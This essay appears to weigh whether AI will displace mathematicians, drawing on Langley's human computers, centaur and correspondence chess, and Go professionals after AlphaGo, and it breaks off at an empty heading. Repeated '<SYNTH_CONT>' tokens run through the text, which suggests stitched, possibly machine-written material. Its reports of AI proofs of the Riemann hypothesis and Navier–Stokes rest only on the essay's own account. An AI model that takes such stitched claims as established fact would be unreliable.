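A week after OpenAI released its hundreds of papers in October, the mathematician Sarah Hart noted in *Reports of my death have been exaggerated* (2026) that "computer" was once a human job title and asked whether "mathematician" would go the same way.

The word "computer" dates back to at least 1613 but was not widely used for a machine until the mid-twentieth century, according to Computational Complexity's *What is a Computer?* (2026). Demand for calculation grew with the Industrial Revolution. In the early twentieth century, computing was becoming a possible career for women with college degrees, alongside teaching and nursing, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Before Computers Were Machines, They Were Women* (2026).

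*When the Computer Wore a Skirt* (McLennan and Gainer, 2012) describes the work of human computers at the Langley aeronautical laboratory in Virginia, which later became part of NASA. In 1935 Langley set up a pool of five women to take over calculations that its engineers had been doing. According to a 1942 document, the computers did more in a morning than an engineer working alone could finish in a day. Langley had 75 computers that year, and by 1946 the department had trained about 400. A junior computer earned $1,440 a year in the 1940s, while men with similar qualifications often started as junior engineers on $2,600.

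Langley acquired an electronic computer from Bell in 1947 but kept the women who worked as its human computers. A group under Sara Bullock programmed the new machine, and the laboratory was still hiring human computers twenty years later. In the mid-1950s, Kathleen Wicker got an assignment with one of NASA's first electronic computers. She recalled that she hardly knew what a computer was and "thought it was a woman", according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*. Human computers worked at Langley into the 1970s. Electronic machines eventually made the profession obsolete, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Hidden Figures and Human Computers* (2018).

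The amount of calculation grew enormously, but the occupation disappeared as machines first surpassed the human computers and then displaced them. Some of the women did well out of the change. Christine Darden, whom Langley hired as a computer in 1967, earned a doctorate and became an engineer specializing in supersonic flight. Others became programmers, but the women could not all have done so at once. During the Second World War about 80 women at the University of Pennsylvania calculated the paths of shells. According to Dudley Observatory's *What Happened to the Women Computers?*, the Army's new ENIAC machine needed six of them as programmers in 1945.

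Ellenberg is right that computers did not put mathematicians out of work, but calculation was not mathematicians' whole job. They were like the engineers at Langley, who handed over a tedious task and kept the rest of their work. Today's mathematicians will be in the same position if proving theorems is only one part of what they are paid for. If they are paid mostly to prove theorems, they will be in the position of Langley's human computers, whose whole job was calculation.

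For more than twenty years after 1947, people and electronic machines calculated side by side at Langley, and anyone who judged by the number of people at work could have thought the partnership permanent. Langley was only one laboratory, and the war and then the space race kept up its demand for calculation, so the change to machine calculation may have been faster elsewhere.

### Centaur Math

Fortnow calls the present partnership "Centaur Math", after the chess term for a team of one human and one engine. He wrote on the blog Computational Complexity on August 19 that mathematicians could still prove theorems that AI could not, that AI could prove some theorems that mathematicians had not, and that the two were strongest together. He added that the centaur period in chess was short.

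He also defined the point at which the partnership would end, calling it "Math AGI", after artificial general intelligence. At that point, with few exceptions, no person could solve a mathematical problem that AI could not. Anyone who still needed a proof would have to pay for more computing or wait for a better model. He thought that AI had not reached this point and might never fully reach it. He also thought that people would recognize it only after AI had gone well past it.

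On this definition, Math AGI does not require AI to solve every problem. P versus NP and infinitely many other questions could stay open, as long as mathematicians could not answer them either. Human provers could therefore have nothing to add even if mathematics has no end.

New doctoral students would ask Fortnow how they could compete with Richard Karp or Avi Wigderson, two of the leading figures in his field. He would reassure them that there were more problems than even Karp and Wigderson had time for. He finds this hard to say about Claude and ChatGPT. Computing costs money, so some problems may remain because nobody will pay to run a machine on them. Those problems would provide paid work only where a mathematician was cheaper than the machine, or where an employer specifically wanted a person to do the research.

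### Claims from August that had failed by December

In late August 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi wrote that AI had not yet produced a mathematical result that needed an extensive new theory. *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet*, published on Schneier on Security, sorts AI's results into two groups. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, such as the Jacobian conjecture, where the hard part was finding the example among a great many possibilities. Others applied known techniques where experts had not thought of using them. In the unit distance problem, the new idea came from algebraic number theory, and Schneier and Rafi think that a specialist in that field who had looked for a counterexample would probably have found one.

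They concluded that AI was "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians", but both were confident that it would one day have that kind of creativity, and guessed that this would happen "sooner rather than later".

Several claims from that month did not last until December:

| Claim in August 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Deng: AI had not yet affected his own fields, partial differential equations and probability | Overtaken for differential equations on September 8, when OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof |
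| The Decoder: the six open Millennium problems were as far out of AI's reach as out of people's | Overtaken by the Riemann hypothesis proof and the Navier–Stokes proofs |
| Schneier and Rafi: AI was nowhere near experienced academic mathematicians | Overtaken for solving stated problems |
| Schneier and Rafi: AI had not developed a substantial new theory to solve a problem | Not clearly overtaken |
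| Fortnow: AI would not settle P versus NP soon | Still open |

*菲尔兹奖得主邓煜：AI尚未冲击我所从事的领域* (张, 2026) reports that Deng made his remark on August 10 at a mathematics event in Beijing. The comment about the Millennium problems comes from The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, which also reports that AI had not solved any problem in the two hardest categories of a benchmark by the research group Epoch AI.

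It is hard to say whether the November proofs needed new theory. Specialists had expected that the method behind the unforced Navier–Stokes proof might work, so it counts as a known technique. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the only prose Alpöge released with the Riemann proof was a four-page announcement, so readers cannot easily tell whether that proof contains a new theory.

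Fortnow is the most open about his mistakes. In early November he wrote that in 2022 he had thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and had not imagined that within five years it would find the proofs itself. He said he had given up predicting what AI would prove next. By then his blog was also discussing an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a basic logic problem takes exponential time to solve.

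Fortnow made an exception for P versus NP. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), dated December 3, he does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". A proof that P and NP differ would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, and he sees no good approach to that. A reader named Patrick replied that AI may soon do the equivalent of hundreds of years of research in months or days, so Fortnow's confidence means ruling out a human proof over centuries. Both could be right, because Math AGI could exist and still not solve the problem.

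### The replies about goalposts and trajectory

Tsimerman thinks people who expect a lasting partnership keep making the same mistake of changing their standard, in a predictable direction, each time AI does what they said it could not. For example, Harris wrote in a June essay that when mathematicians discuss becoming obsolete, the "point of no return" is often an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Five months later mathematicians had such a proof, and most of the discussion moved on to explanation and understanding. In September the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complained of a "neverending shell game" in which people dismiss each new result and name another that would really change their minds (Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*).

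Greg Burnham, who works on measuring AI's abilities at Epoch AI, told Understanding AI that mathematicians, like many others, are tempted to comment on what AI can do now without considering where its abilities are heading. He did not claim to know the answer, and thought the summer's evidence was consistent both with AI hitting a ceiling before it reached genuinely new ideas and with its continuing to improve. The autumn's results are strong evidence against a ceiling on solving stated problems, but Burnham's uncertainty still seems right for new theories.

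In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman defends moving the goalposts. He argues that most theorems have no direct practical use and matter because people value them, so part of a mathematician's job is deciding which questions are worth asking. If someone discovered at noon how to make gold, he writes, nobody would accuse appraisers of moving the goalposts when its price collapsed by dinner. He says AI can help people explore and evaluate questions, but "a machine cannot decide what matters to *us*".

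Braverman and Tsimerman are mostly talking about different things. Tsimerman objects to forecasts of what AI will be unable to do, and such forecasts have a poor record. Braverman defends the right to choose what to value, which no machine result can refute. Deng's remark about redefining technical details may describe what mathematicians will choose to work on, and that could hold however good AI becomes. It may also be a forecast that people will always be better than AI at the part they keep, but that forecast would need evidence that AI will be slower to develop new theories than it was to solve open problems.

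## What happened to chess after computers became stronger than people

People still play chess for money, a fact that both sides of the argument about mathematics cite, but some forms of chess have fared better than others since Deep Blue's win. Tournament chess has done well, teams of one human and one engine have lost their purpose, and top-level correspondence chess now rarely produces a winner. The difference depends mostly on whether the rules allow engines and whether anyone can enforce those rules.

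### The size of the gap

Engines took about ten years to become clearly stronger than the best players. In 2003, six years after losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov drew a four-game match with X3D Fritz, a program that ran on four Intel processors instead of a purpose-built machine. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the reigning world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, 4 to 2, and organizers mostly stopped holding such matches.

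Chess players measure strength by Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised. Players gain rating points when they score better than expected from their ratings and lose them when they score worse. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)) per game, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half.

Magnus Carlsen, the strongest player of the past fifteen years, has a rating of about 2,840, while the best engines are rated roughly 3,600 on engine rating lists. Under the Elo formula, this 760-point gap gives Carlsen an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(760/400)), or about 1.2 percent, which is equivalent to two or three draws in a hundred games.

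This figure is rough because people are rated on games against people, and engines on games against engines. The formula uses only rating differences, so adding 300 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. Putting both on one scale would take many serious games between top players and engines, and there have been few since 2006. The conclusion does not depend on the exact number, because even a gap of 500 points would give Carlsen an expected score of about 5 percent.

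### Players and spectators

It is hard to find one measure of participation that covers the years before and after 1997. The International Chess Federation (FIDE) has several times as many players on its rating list as it had then, but it has also changed the minimum rating. In 1997 a player needed a rating of about 2,000 to be listed. By 2012 a rating of 1,000 was enough, and in 2024 FIDE raised the minimum to 1,400. In November 2026 FIDE added a "Chess by the Numbers" section to its championship website, with data on ratings and participation. The data cover more than a decade, according to ChessBase (2026), but do not go back to the years around Deep Blue.

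The biggest growth has been in online accounts. Chess.com, the largest playing site, opened in 2007 and passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022 and 200 million in 2025. One person can have several accounts, and many are inactive, so these figures don't measure the number of players.

Engines had been stronger than any human player for well over a decade when chess boomed in 2020. That spring the pandemic closed chess clubs and kept people at home, and streamers on Twitch drew large audiences to online games. In October Netflix released *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy, which it said 62 million households watched in the first four weeks. Anyone could already find a well-matched opponent online at any hour. The boom therefore shows that stronger machines do not put people off chess, but it gives little reason to think that they attracted anyone.

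*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) comes close to isolating the effect of chess computers on tournament attendance. It compares players who could buy the machines in the 1970s and 1980s with players who could not, and finds that those with access entered fewer tournaments. It suggests that people had been entering some events mainly to practise, and could now practise at home. Chess computers were popular long before they were strong. Worldwide sales rose from about 300,000 in 1979 to 1.4 million in 1981, and by 1987 more than a million West Germans had access to one.

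Engines may have done more to help spectators follow games than to increase attendance. In late November 2026 the world champion, Gukesh Dommaraju of India, began a 14-game match in Geneva against Javokhir Sindarov of Uzbekistan. The official broadcast has three well-known players as commentators, along with a move predictor, estimates of each side's winning chances and a running evaluation of the position, according to ChessBase's *World-class commentary meets cutting-edge technology at Salesforce FIDE World Championship Match* (2026). These tools let viewers who couldn't judge the position themselves see at once when a champion has made a mistake. Before 1997 only strong players could spot such mistakes, and usually not until after the game.

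The match also attracts people with no special interest in computers. *It's Time To Find Out If Gukesh Dommaraju Is Still A Champion* (2026), an article on the general sports site Defector, previews it as the possible start of a rivalry between two young stars. Salesforce, a software company that sells AI products, is paying to put its name on the match, though the players are not allowed to use AI.

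### What players earn

Nobody seems to have counted carefully how many people make a living from playing chess alone. Häggström admits that his figure of fewer than a hundred is only what people "often" say. He thinks several thousand more make a living by combining prize money with coaching, writing and similar work. If he is right, most chess professionals already earn part of their income by teaching and explaining, much as mathematicians do.

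Prize money is concentrated at the top. The 2026 title match has a fund of $2.5 million, including $200,000 for each game a player wins, according to *Sindorov va Gukesh o‘rtasidagi jahon chempionligi bahsining mukofot jamg‘armasi ma’lum* (2026), a report by Uzbekistan's state news agency, UZA. After a close match, the winner would get $1.3 million and the loser $1.2 million. Prizes are much smaller one step down. FIDE reports that a 2026 event on the Grand Chess Tour, a circuit for elite players, had a total fund of $200,000, and that the Indian grandmaster Praggnanandhaa won $50,000 of it by finishing ahead of Sindarov.

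These sums do not show rapid growth. Kasparov and Anatoly Karpov played for about $3 million in 1990, seven years before Deep Blue's win, and that would be worth far more in today's money. Politics and sponsors' tastes have affected championship purses at least as much as computers have. Engines have not raised elite players' pay, but these players have kept an income that was always limited to a few people, and some have added to it by streaming.

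### Centaur chess

Kasparov responded to his defeat by proposing that humans and machines should play together. In June 1998, in León, Spain, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov played six games of what he called Advanced Chess, each using a computer. The match ended 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess. With computers helping both players avoid tactical errors, Kasparov's greater skill at calculation no longer gave him an advantage.

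In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, in which teams could combine any number of people and computers. Grandmasters entered with strong machines. The winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and a good method for deciding which program to consult and when to distrust it. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good procedure could beat a strong player with a machine and a poor procedure. Management writers have repeated the story as evidence that people will continue to work alongside AI.

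The amateurs' success in 2005 is good evidence only about that period. They contributed mostly by choosing between engines that made different mistakes, and that skill became less valuable as the engines made fewer of them. *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and engine tournaments, and found that adopting engines made their traditional abilities obsolete as a source of advantage. The players who did well with an engine were not especially the ones who did well without one.

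No single match marks the end of the partnership between human players and engines. Häggström dates its end to the late 2010s and says it was never a prominent part of chess. On the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow writes that any human would now play worse by overruling the engine. The period from 1998 to the late 2010s, about twenty years, is a rough guide to how long human help mattered in chess. The best evidence for when it stopped mattering comes from a form of the game in which players have consulted engines throughout.

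### Correspondence chess

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs a world championship in correspondence chess, a slow form of the game in which players can use engines. The final usually has 17 players, who each play 16 games. The winners' scores over sixty years show that human skill gradually stopped mattering.

The ICCF's tables *World Championship 22 Final* and *World Championship 29 Final* cover the middle of this period, and a forum post, *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, gives result counts for a later final.

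| Final | Years | Result at the top |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1965–1968 | Hans Berliner finished with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field |
| 22nd | 2007–2010 | Two players scored 11½ out of 16; Aleksandr Dronov, with seven wins, took the title |
| 29th | 2015–2018 | Dronov won with 9½ out of 16 and three wins |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | Jon Edwards won with two wins and 14 draws; 119 of the 136 games ended in draws |
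| 33rd | 2022–2025 | Ten players shared the title; every game played to a finish ended in a draw |
| 34th | Since 2024 | By August 2026, 54 percent of the games had finished, all in draws |

The ICCF's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) confirms the numbers Häggström gave for the 33rd final. The ten champions were the players whose games against Dronov were unfinished when he died.

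Even the 17 decisive games of the 32nd final overstate the human contribution, because one player lost 13 of them. Only four of the remaining 120 games were decisive. Edwards, the American who won the final, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. He also ran neural-network engines over his best games from earlier decades and found serious errors in almost all of them.

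Edwards nonetheless thought he had contributed something. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he says that his new ideas were "human inspired" and that he used the computer to check them. He thought engines still fell short at long-term planning in positions where the pawns are locked together. His game in the final against Sergey Osipov, of Russia, is an example. Edwards wanted to provoke Osipov into pushing one pawn all the way down the board, after which White's rooks would break through. It took him 37 moves to get the pawn to the first square he needed. He thought he could force it further, but that would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after fifty such moves. He tried another route, and the game ended in a draw.

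Earlier, such plans had won games. In one, a published opening book recommended a line that engines of the time also favoured, although it led to a drawn endgame. Edwards found a different move that led to an endgame he could win, but the win was too many moves away for the engines to calculate. He says that neural-network engines changed everything when they arrived around 2021.

A human partner might still add something despite the draws. Chess is probably a draw with good play on both sides, and even a slightly better partnership cannot beat a player who makes no mistakes. Because of this problem, organizers of engine tournaments start many games from lopsided positions to get decisive results. Still, the record shows that nobody can earn a title any more by understanding chess better than the other players.

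People still play correspondence chess, however. According to the next year's *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026), 221 players entered the preliminary round of the world championship, up from 180 the year before. Entries for another class of tournament, which players enter to earn titles, fell from 1,086 in 2024 to exactly 1,000 in 2025. The ICCF awarded 841 new titles in the 14 months to May 2026, compared with 462 in the previous 12 months, according to the *Report of the Qualifications Commissioner to the ICCF Congress 2026* (Frerichs, 2026). The increase may partly reflect how hard it has become to lose.

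The ICCF could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part in the 34th final, so it started with 15. Tani proposed postponing the 35th to 2027 because it might have the same problem. Hundreds of people still enjoy correspondence chess for its own sake, but the best players have less reason to spend two or three years on a final that nobody can win. Few players ever made a living from the game, so there was almost no paid work for engines to replace.

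### Draws, openings and shuffled pieces

Top players have also become harder to beat in games without engines, partly because of what they learn from engines beforehand. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), three-quarters of the games in the first official championship match, in 1886, had a winner, but fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Carlsen's five title matches did. The column attributes the change to skill, since modern players make far fewer mistakes. All twelve slow games of the 2018 match between Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana were drawn, which had never happened before in a championship.

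Engines have changed the opening more than any other part of the game. Grandmasters now prepare long sequences of computer-checked moves, and their opponents have often prepared the same ones. Edwards describes a free Chinese database that rates every opening move and variation, and commercial databases that store users' own analyses. This preparation has made play richer in some ways, because engines showed that some moves players had considered dubious were playable. But it also rewards memory, and a player who has memorized the right replies may not need to think until the twentieth move.

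One remedy is to shuffle the pieces. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed a version of chess in which the organizer draws the arrangement of the back row at random, the same for both sides. There are 960 possible arrangements, too many for anyone to prepare. People call it Chess960, Fischer Random or, more recently, Freestyle chess. The newest name comes from a series of tournaments that Carlsen and the German entrepreneur Jan Henric Buettner started in 2024 and expanded into a tour in 2025. Shuffling the pieces protects players only from their opponents' preparation, so these events also ban engines during play, unlike the unrelated freestyle tournament of 2005, which allowed them.

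Correspondence players tried the same idea earlier, without banning engines, but finals eventually began to end in ties. The ICCF has held a world cup in Chess960 since 2014. The first seven finals each had a single winner. The eighth had two joint winners, the ninth had eight and the tenth had two. Shuffling the pieces makes memorized openings useless, but an engine can analyse an unfamiliar position as easily as a familiar one.

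### Cheating and how organizers police it

The ban on engines became harder to enforce once a phone could run a program that could beat the world champion. For a strong player, a signal that a position contains a winning move may be enough to decide a game, and such infrequent help is hard to detect.

Chess.com and Lichess rely mainly on statistics to detect cheating, since nobody can see an online player's room. They compare a player's moves with an engine's and look for play too accurate for the player's strength. Neither method is certain, and any player can match the engine for a single game, so the sites usually examine several games before acting. Chess.com closes the accounts of people it catches but lets them appeal, while Lichess may pair suspected cheaters with one another without telling them. The sites have caught titled players, including grandmasters. At in-person tournaments,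 arbiters can search people, ban phones from the hall and delay the broadcast of moves so that an accomplice outside cannot help in time.

Suspicion of cheating does damage even when organizers find no evidence. In September 2022 Carlsen withdrew from a tournament in St. Louis after losing to the 19-year-old American grandmaster Hans Niemann, and then accused him of cheating. Niemann admitted that he had cheated in some online games when he was younger, but denied ever cheating at the board. FIDE found no evidence that he had, and fined Carlsen for leaving the tournament without a valid reason. The two settled a lawsuit over the accusation in 2023. Chess has contained the problem, as Häggström says, but this gets harder as devices shrink. The rule works well enough because a game happens in one room over a few hours.

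### What people have learned from machines

Gaessler and Piezunka's study of chess computers is unusual in having a good comparison group, Soviet players during the Cold War. Commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but hardly anyone in the Soviet Union could get one until about 1989, because a Western embargo kept microchips out and no Soviet manufacturer made a competing product. The study followed about 20,000 players through more than 500,000 tournament games between 1970 and 2000.

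Before 1977, the ratings of Western and Soviet players changed in parallel. Western players then gained on Soviet ones, and the difference faded after 1989, when both could buy chess computers. Access to the computers raised ratings by about 11 Elo points on average. By the rating formula, that increases a player's expected score against a previously equal opponent from 50 percent to about 51.6 percent.

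This gain is small, but it is an average over everyone in regions where the computers were on sale, so the people who owned one probably gained more. Two details strengthen the case that the computers caused it. Early computers always played the same first moves with the white pieces, so people tended to practise with White, and their play with White improved more. The gain was also limited to players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time. A third measure, the average amount by which a player's moves fell short of the best available move, also showed a gain, but the estimate was too imprecise to count for much.

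People who lived far from other players benefited most from early chess computers, which supports the idea that the computers replaced scarce human partners. But players with access to the computers became worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders, since the computers made fewer of them than tired people do.

A harder question is whether people can learn something from an engine that no human player knew. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find such knowledge inside AlphaZero's neural network and teach it to grandmasters. The network converts each chess position into a long list of numbers. For a given position, AlphaZero's search also yields a preferred sequence of moves and some worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction in the space of these lists, a vector v, along which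 the preferred sequence always scored at least as high as the worse one:

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step of the two sequences,

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's lists for the positions in the better and worse sequences. Among the vectors that satisfied this, they chose the one that used as few of the numbers as possible. Each such vector was a candidate for a chess concept, and most candidates were useless. They kept a concept only if an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero did not already have it and could learn it from examples, a step that eliminated 97.6 percent. They then discarded a further 27.1 percent because the concepts were no more typical of AlphaZero's games than of games between people.

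Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the experiment. Each first tried puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's solutions, given as sequences of moves without explanation, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

All four did better the second time. Their scores rose from 0 to 5 out of 12, from 4 to 7 out of 12, from 3 to 5 out of 12, and from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Together they went from 13 correct answers in 52 to 24 in 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

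In one of the first puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square in the centre. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The seemingly wasted move helps White because the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. The grandmaster, who had missed the idea, called it "clever" after seeing AlphaZero's line.

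The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) shows that the very best players can learn unfamiliar ideas from a machine's examples, but not how much of their improvement came from the concepts themselves. The study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers. The preprint acknowledges that the first round may simply have encouraged the grandmasters to look for stranger moves. It also reports that grandmasters sometimes wrote down AlphaZero's move in the final round and then chose another, perhaps because they trusted the familiar strategy more. One of them found the right move for a concept before the teaching and the wrong one afterwards.

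Chess engines are now stronger than every human player, but they have not replaced the few players who earn money from sponsors, spectators and students, at least in the forms of chess where organizers can keep engines out. Where the rules allow engines, people still play, but human skill no longer decides who wins.

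## What happened to Go after AlphaGo

Engines surpassed Go players about twenty years after Deep Blue's win. Chess engines took roughly a decade to go from beating the world champion once to being clearly stronger than everyone, while Go engines took about a year. Engines have not displaced Go professionals, who still have fans and win prize money. But one of the greatest players of all time retired because of the engines, and others say the game has lost much of its creativity. Professional Go was already in trouble in some places for reasons unrelated to computers.

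### The match against Lee Sedol

When Lee Sedol, then 33, played AlphaGo in Seoul in March 2016, most professionals expected him to win. In the second game, AlphaGo's 37th move put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally above one of Lee's. Players traditionally contest the third and fourth lines early on, because a stone on the fifth lets the opponent take solid territory underneath it. DeepMind's engineers found that AlphaGo had estimated, from what it had learned from human games, a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play the move. It chose the move anyway after searching ahead.

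Lee thought for more than 12 minutes before replying to AlphaGo's move, and went on to lose. According to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), Lee said he had considered AlphaGo a probability calculator until he saw that move, which convinced him that it was creative. Dean teaches the underlying methods at Cornell, and his view is closer to that of the DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo "a very, very simple program".

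Lee won the fourth game with a surprising move of his own, the 78th, which AlphaGo followed with a string of poor moves. *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a retrospective in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, describes the win as the only one a human has had over a top program in an official match on equal terms. A stronger version of AlphaGo won 60 online games in a row, and in May 2017 it beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0. Ke, who was 19, wept after the last game.

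No human has had a Go rating above about 3,900, while DeepMind reported 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero, as Beheim (2025) notes in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*. Under the rating formula used in chess, a human rated 3,900 would win about six in ten thousand games against AlphaGo Zero. This estimate is as rough as the one for Carlsen, for the same reason.

### Why Lee stopped playing

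Lee retired in November 2019, telling the Yonhap news agency that he could not beat AI even if he became the best player in the world. In a later interview, which The Decoder quotes in *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling*, he said that losing to AI had meant his "entire world was collapsing". AI may not have been the whole reason he retired, since he was 36, no longer near the top of the rankings, and had quarrelled with the Korean players' association, but he has given much the same explanation since.

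Lee Sedol's fullest account of why he lost his reason for playing is in Michelle Kim's 2026 feature for MIT Technology Review, reproduced by Griffin (2026) as *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*. Lee had learned Go as an art, and he thinks that copying moves from an answer key is not art. He had been proud of advancing the game's technique and showing fans something new.

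Lee quit because engines had surpassed people at finding new ideas, the part of the game he cared about most. Engines did not displace him, since tournaments would still have paid him to play. In August 2026, according to the Korean newspaper Financial News, he called himself someone who had also lost his job to AI, though he added that there was no need to panic. He now teaches at a university, gives talks and designs board games.

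Ke Jie kept playing, but in 2021 he told a Chinese news outlet that seeing the same openings again and again was tiring and painful. By contrast, Shin Jin-seo, the South Korean who now leads the world rankings, told Kim that AI gives him a reason to keep improving. Shin was about to turn 16 when Lee lost, and he has used engines throughout his adult career. Financial News reported in September that Lee compared the gap between himself and Shin to that between heaven and earth, and attributed it to learning from AI.

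### How professionals train now

Shin Jin-seo studies with KataGo for more than ten hours a day. The program marks its top move with a blue spot and shows the winning chances for the alternatives, but not the reasons, so he moves the stones around on the screen to work out why that move ranks first. Kim Chae-young, one of the leading female players, learned Go from her father, a professional. She told Michelle Kim that she had needed time to abandon everything she knew, because intuition she had built over years turned out to be wrong.

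Other women have found the engines liberating. Professionals used to improve mainly by studying with the top players, nearly all of them men, in circles that women found hard to enter, but now anyone can study with KataGo. In 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament, where she lost to Shin Jin-seo. Chess computers had similarly helped players who lived far from strong opponents.

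A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (*baduk* is the Korean name for Go) found that Shin Jin-seo's moves matched the engine's 37.5 percent of the time, against an average of 28.5 percent. Not all of these matches are copied moves, because good players often find the best move without help. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found that about 40 percent of professionals' early moves since 1950 matched KataGo's first choice, though most of those games took place before strong engines existed. A rise in the match rate is better evidence of copying, and *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017, when strong engines became public.

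### Whether professionals play better

The best-known study of the question is *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023). It covers more than 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of their games. For each position, the researchers had KataGo choose a move, then estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 52 percent chance of winning and the professional's gave 49 percent, the professional's move scored 97.

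Professionals' scores hardly changed for 66 years and then climbed after 2016 and 2017. Their novel moves also changed. A novel move is the first in a game to create a sequence that no earlier recorded game contained. These moves began to come earlier in the game, and they got better. Before AlphaGo they scored on average 0.61 points below other moves, and afterwards only 0.09 points below.

Ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chance each, as estimated by KataGo. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so the gains add up to about 18 points. However, KataGo's estimates assume very strong play for the rest of the game, and people can easily lose that much with one later mistake. A competitive player who writes as TuesdayBornWhale (2025) argues in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* that the same data suggest engines have had a minimal effect on human performance.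 Many professionals also learn from KataGo, so any systematic error in its judgment would make their moves look better than they are.

Better evidence on why players improved comes from a natural experiment in South Korea, summarised in *Computers and chess masters*, a study of how engines have affected elite chess players. Go players doing military service could not use the new engines and did not improve significantly, while their peers outside the army did. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) suggests that players gained little from seeing an engine's moves alone, and improved once they could see the reasoning behind them.

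### Understanding or memory

Memorising the engine's openings cannot explain all of the improvement in Go players' moves. When Minkyu Shin and colleagues removed every move that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still improved. They also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, by which point 99 percent of games have left all recorded sequences, and in replies to an opponent who had just departed from the engine's line. The tests do not show how much of the gain comes from understanding.

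A less encouraging change is that professionals came to play a narrower range of *joseki*, the standard corner sequences that players have built up over centuries. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) studied the first eight moves in each corner in nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. Before the first strong public engine appeared in 2017, the four most popular sequences made up between 8 and 13 percent of the total. The top four's share then rose to 37 percent. A standard measure of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is like going from 200 equally popular sequences to 20. The new favourites are better balanced than the old ones, and one that professionals had almost never played reached 18.7 percent.

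So games became more novel while corner play became more uniform, which is possible because players can combine a few standard corner sequences in many ways across the whole board. Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, says the engines' main lesson was that a player can break off almost any standard sequence early and play elsewhere.

The narrowing of openings also has older causes. Beheim analysed the first two moves of more than 118,000 games since 1600. These moves were most diverse during the experiments of the early twentieth century and least diverse in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee. Engines caused a sharp shift around 2018, but the rate of change returned to its earlier level within a few years.

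In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked beyond the opening. They used KataGo to estimate how much the fate of each group of stones depended on the others, and combined the estimates into one number for the whole board. By this measure, professionals' games have become more entangled and closer to those of engines. The timing doesn't fully support the title, because the increase began around 2008, when programs still needed large handicaps to beat professionals, although it peaked in the years just after AlphaGo. People's error rates still rise as fights accumulate, while engines' error rates stay low.

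Nam Chi-hyung, a professor of Go at Myongji University, told Michelle Kim that top players can imitate the engines' moves but have not yet worked out the general principles behind them. Kim Chae-young describes what she learns as a gut feeling. Professionals seem to have learned more than memorised answers but less than a theory they could explain.

### Who gained most

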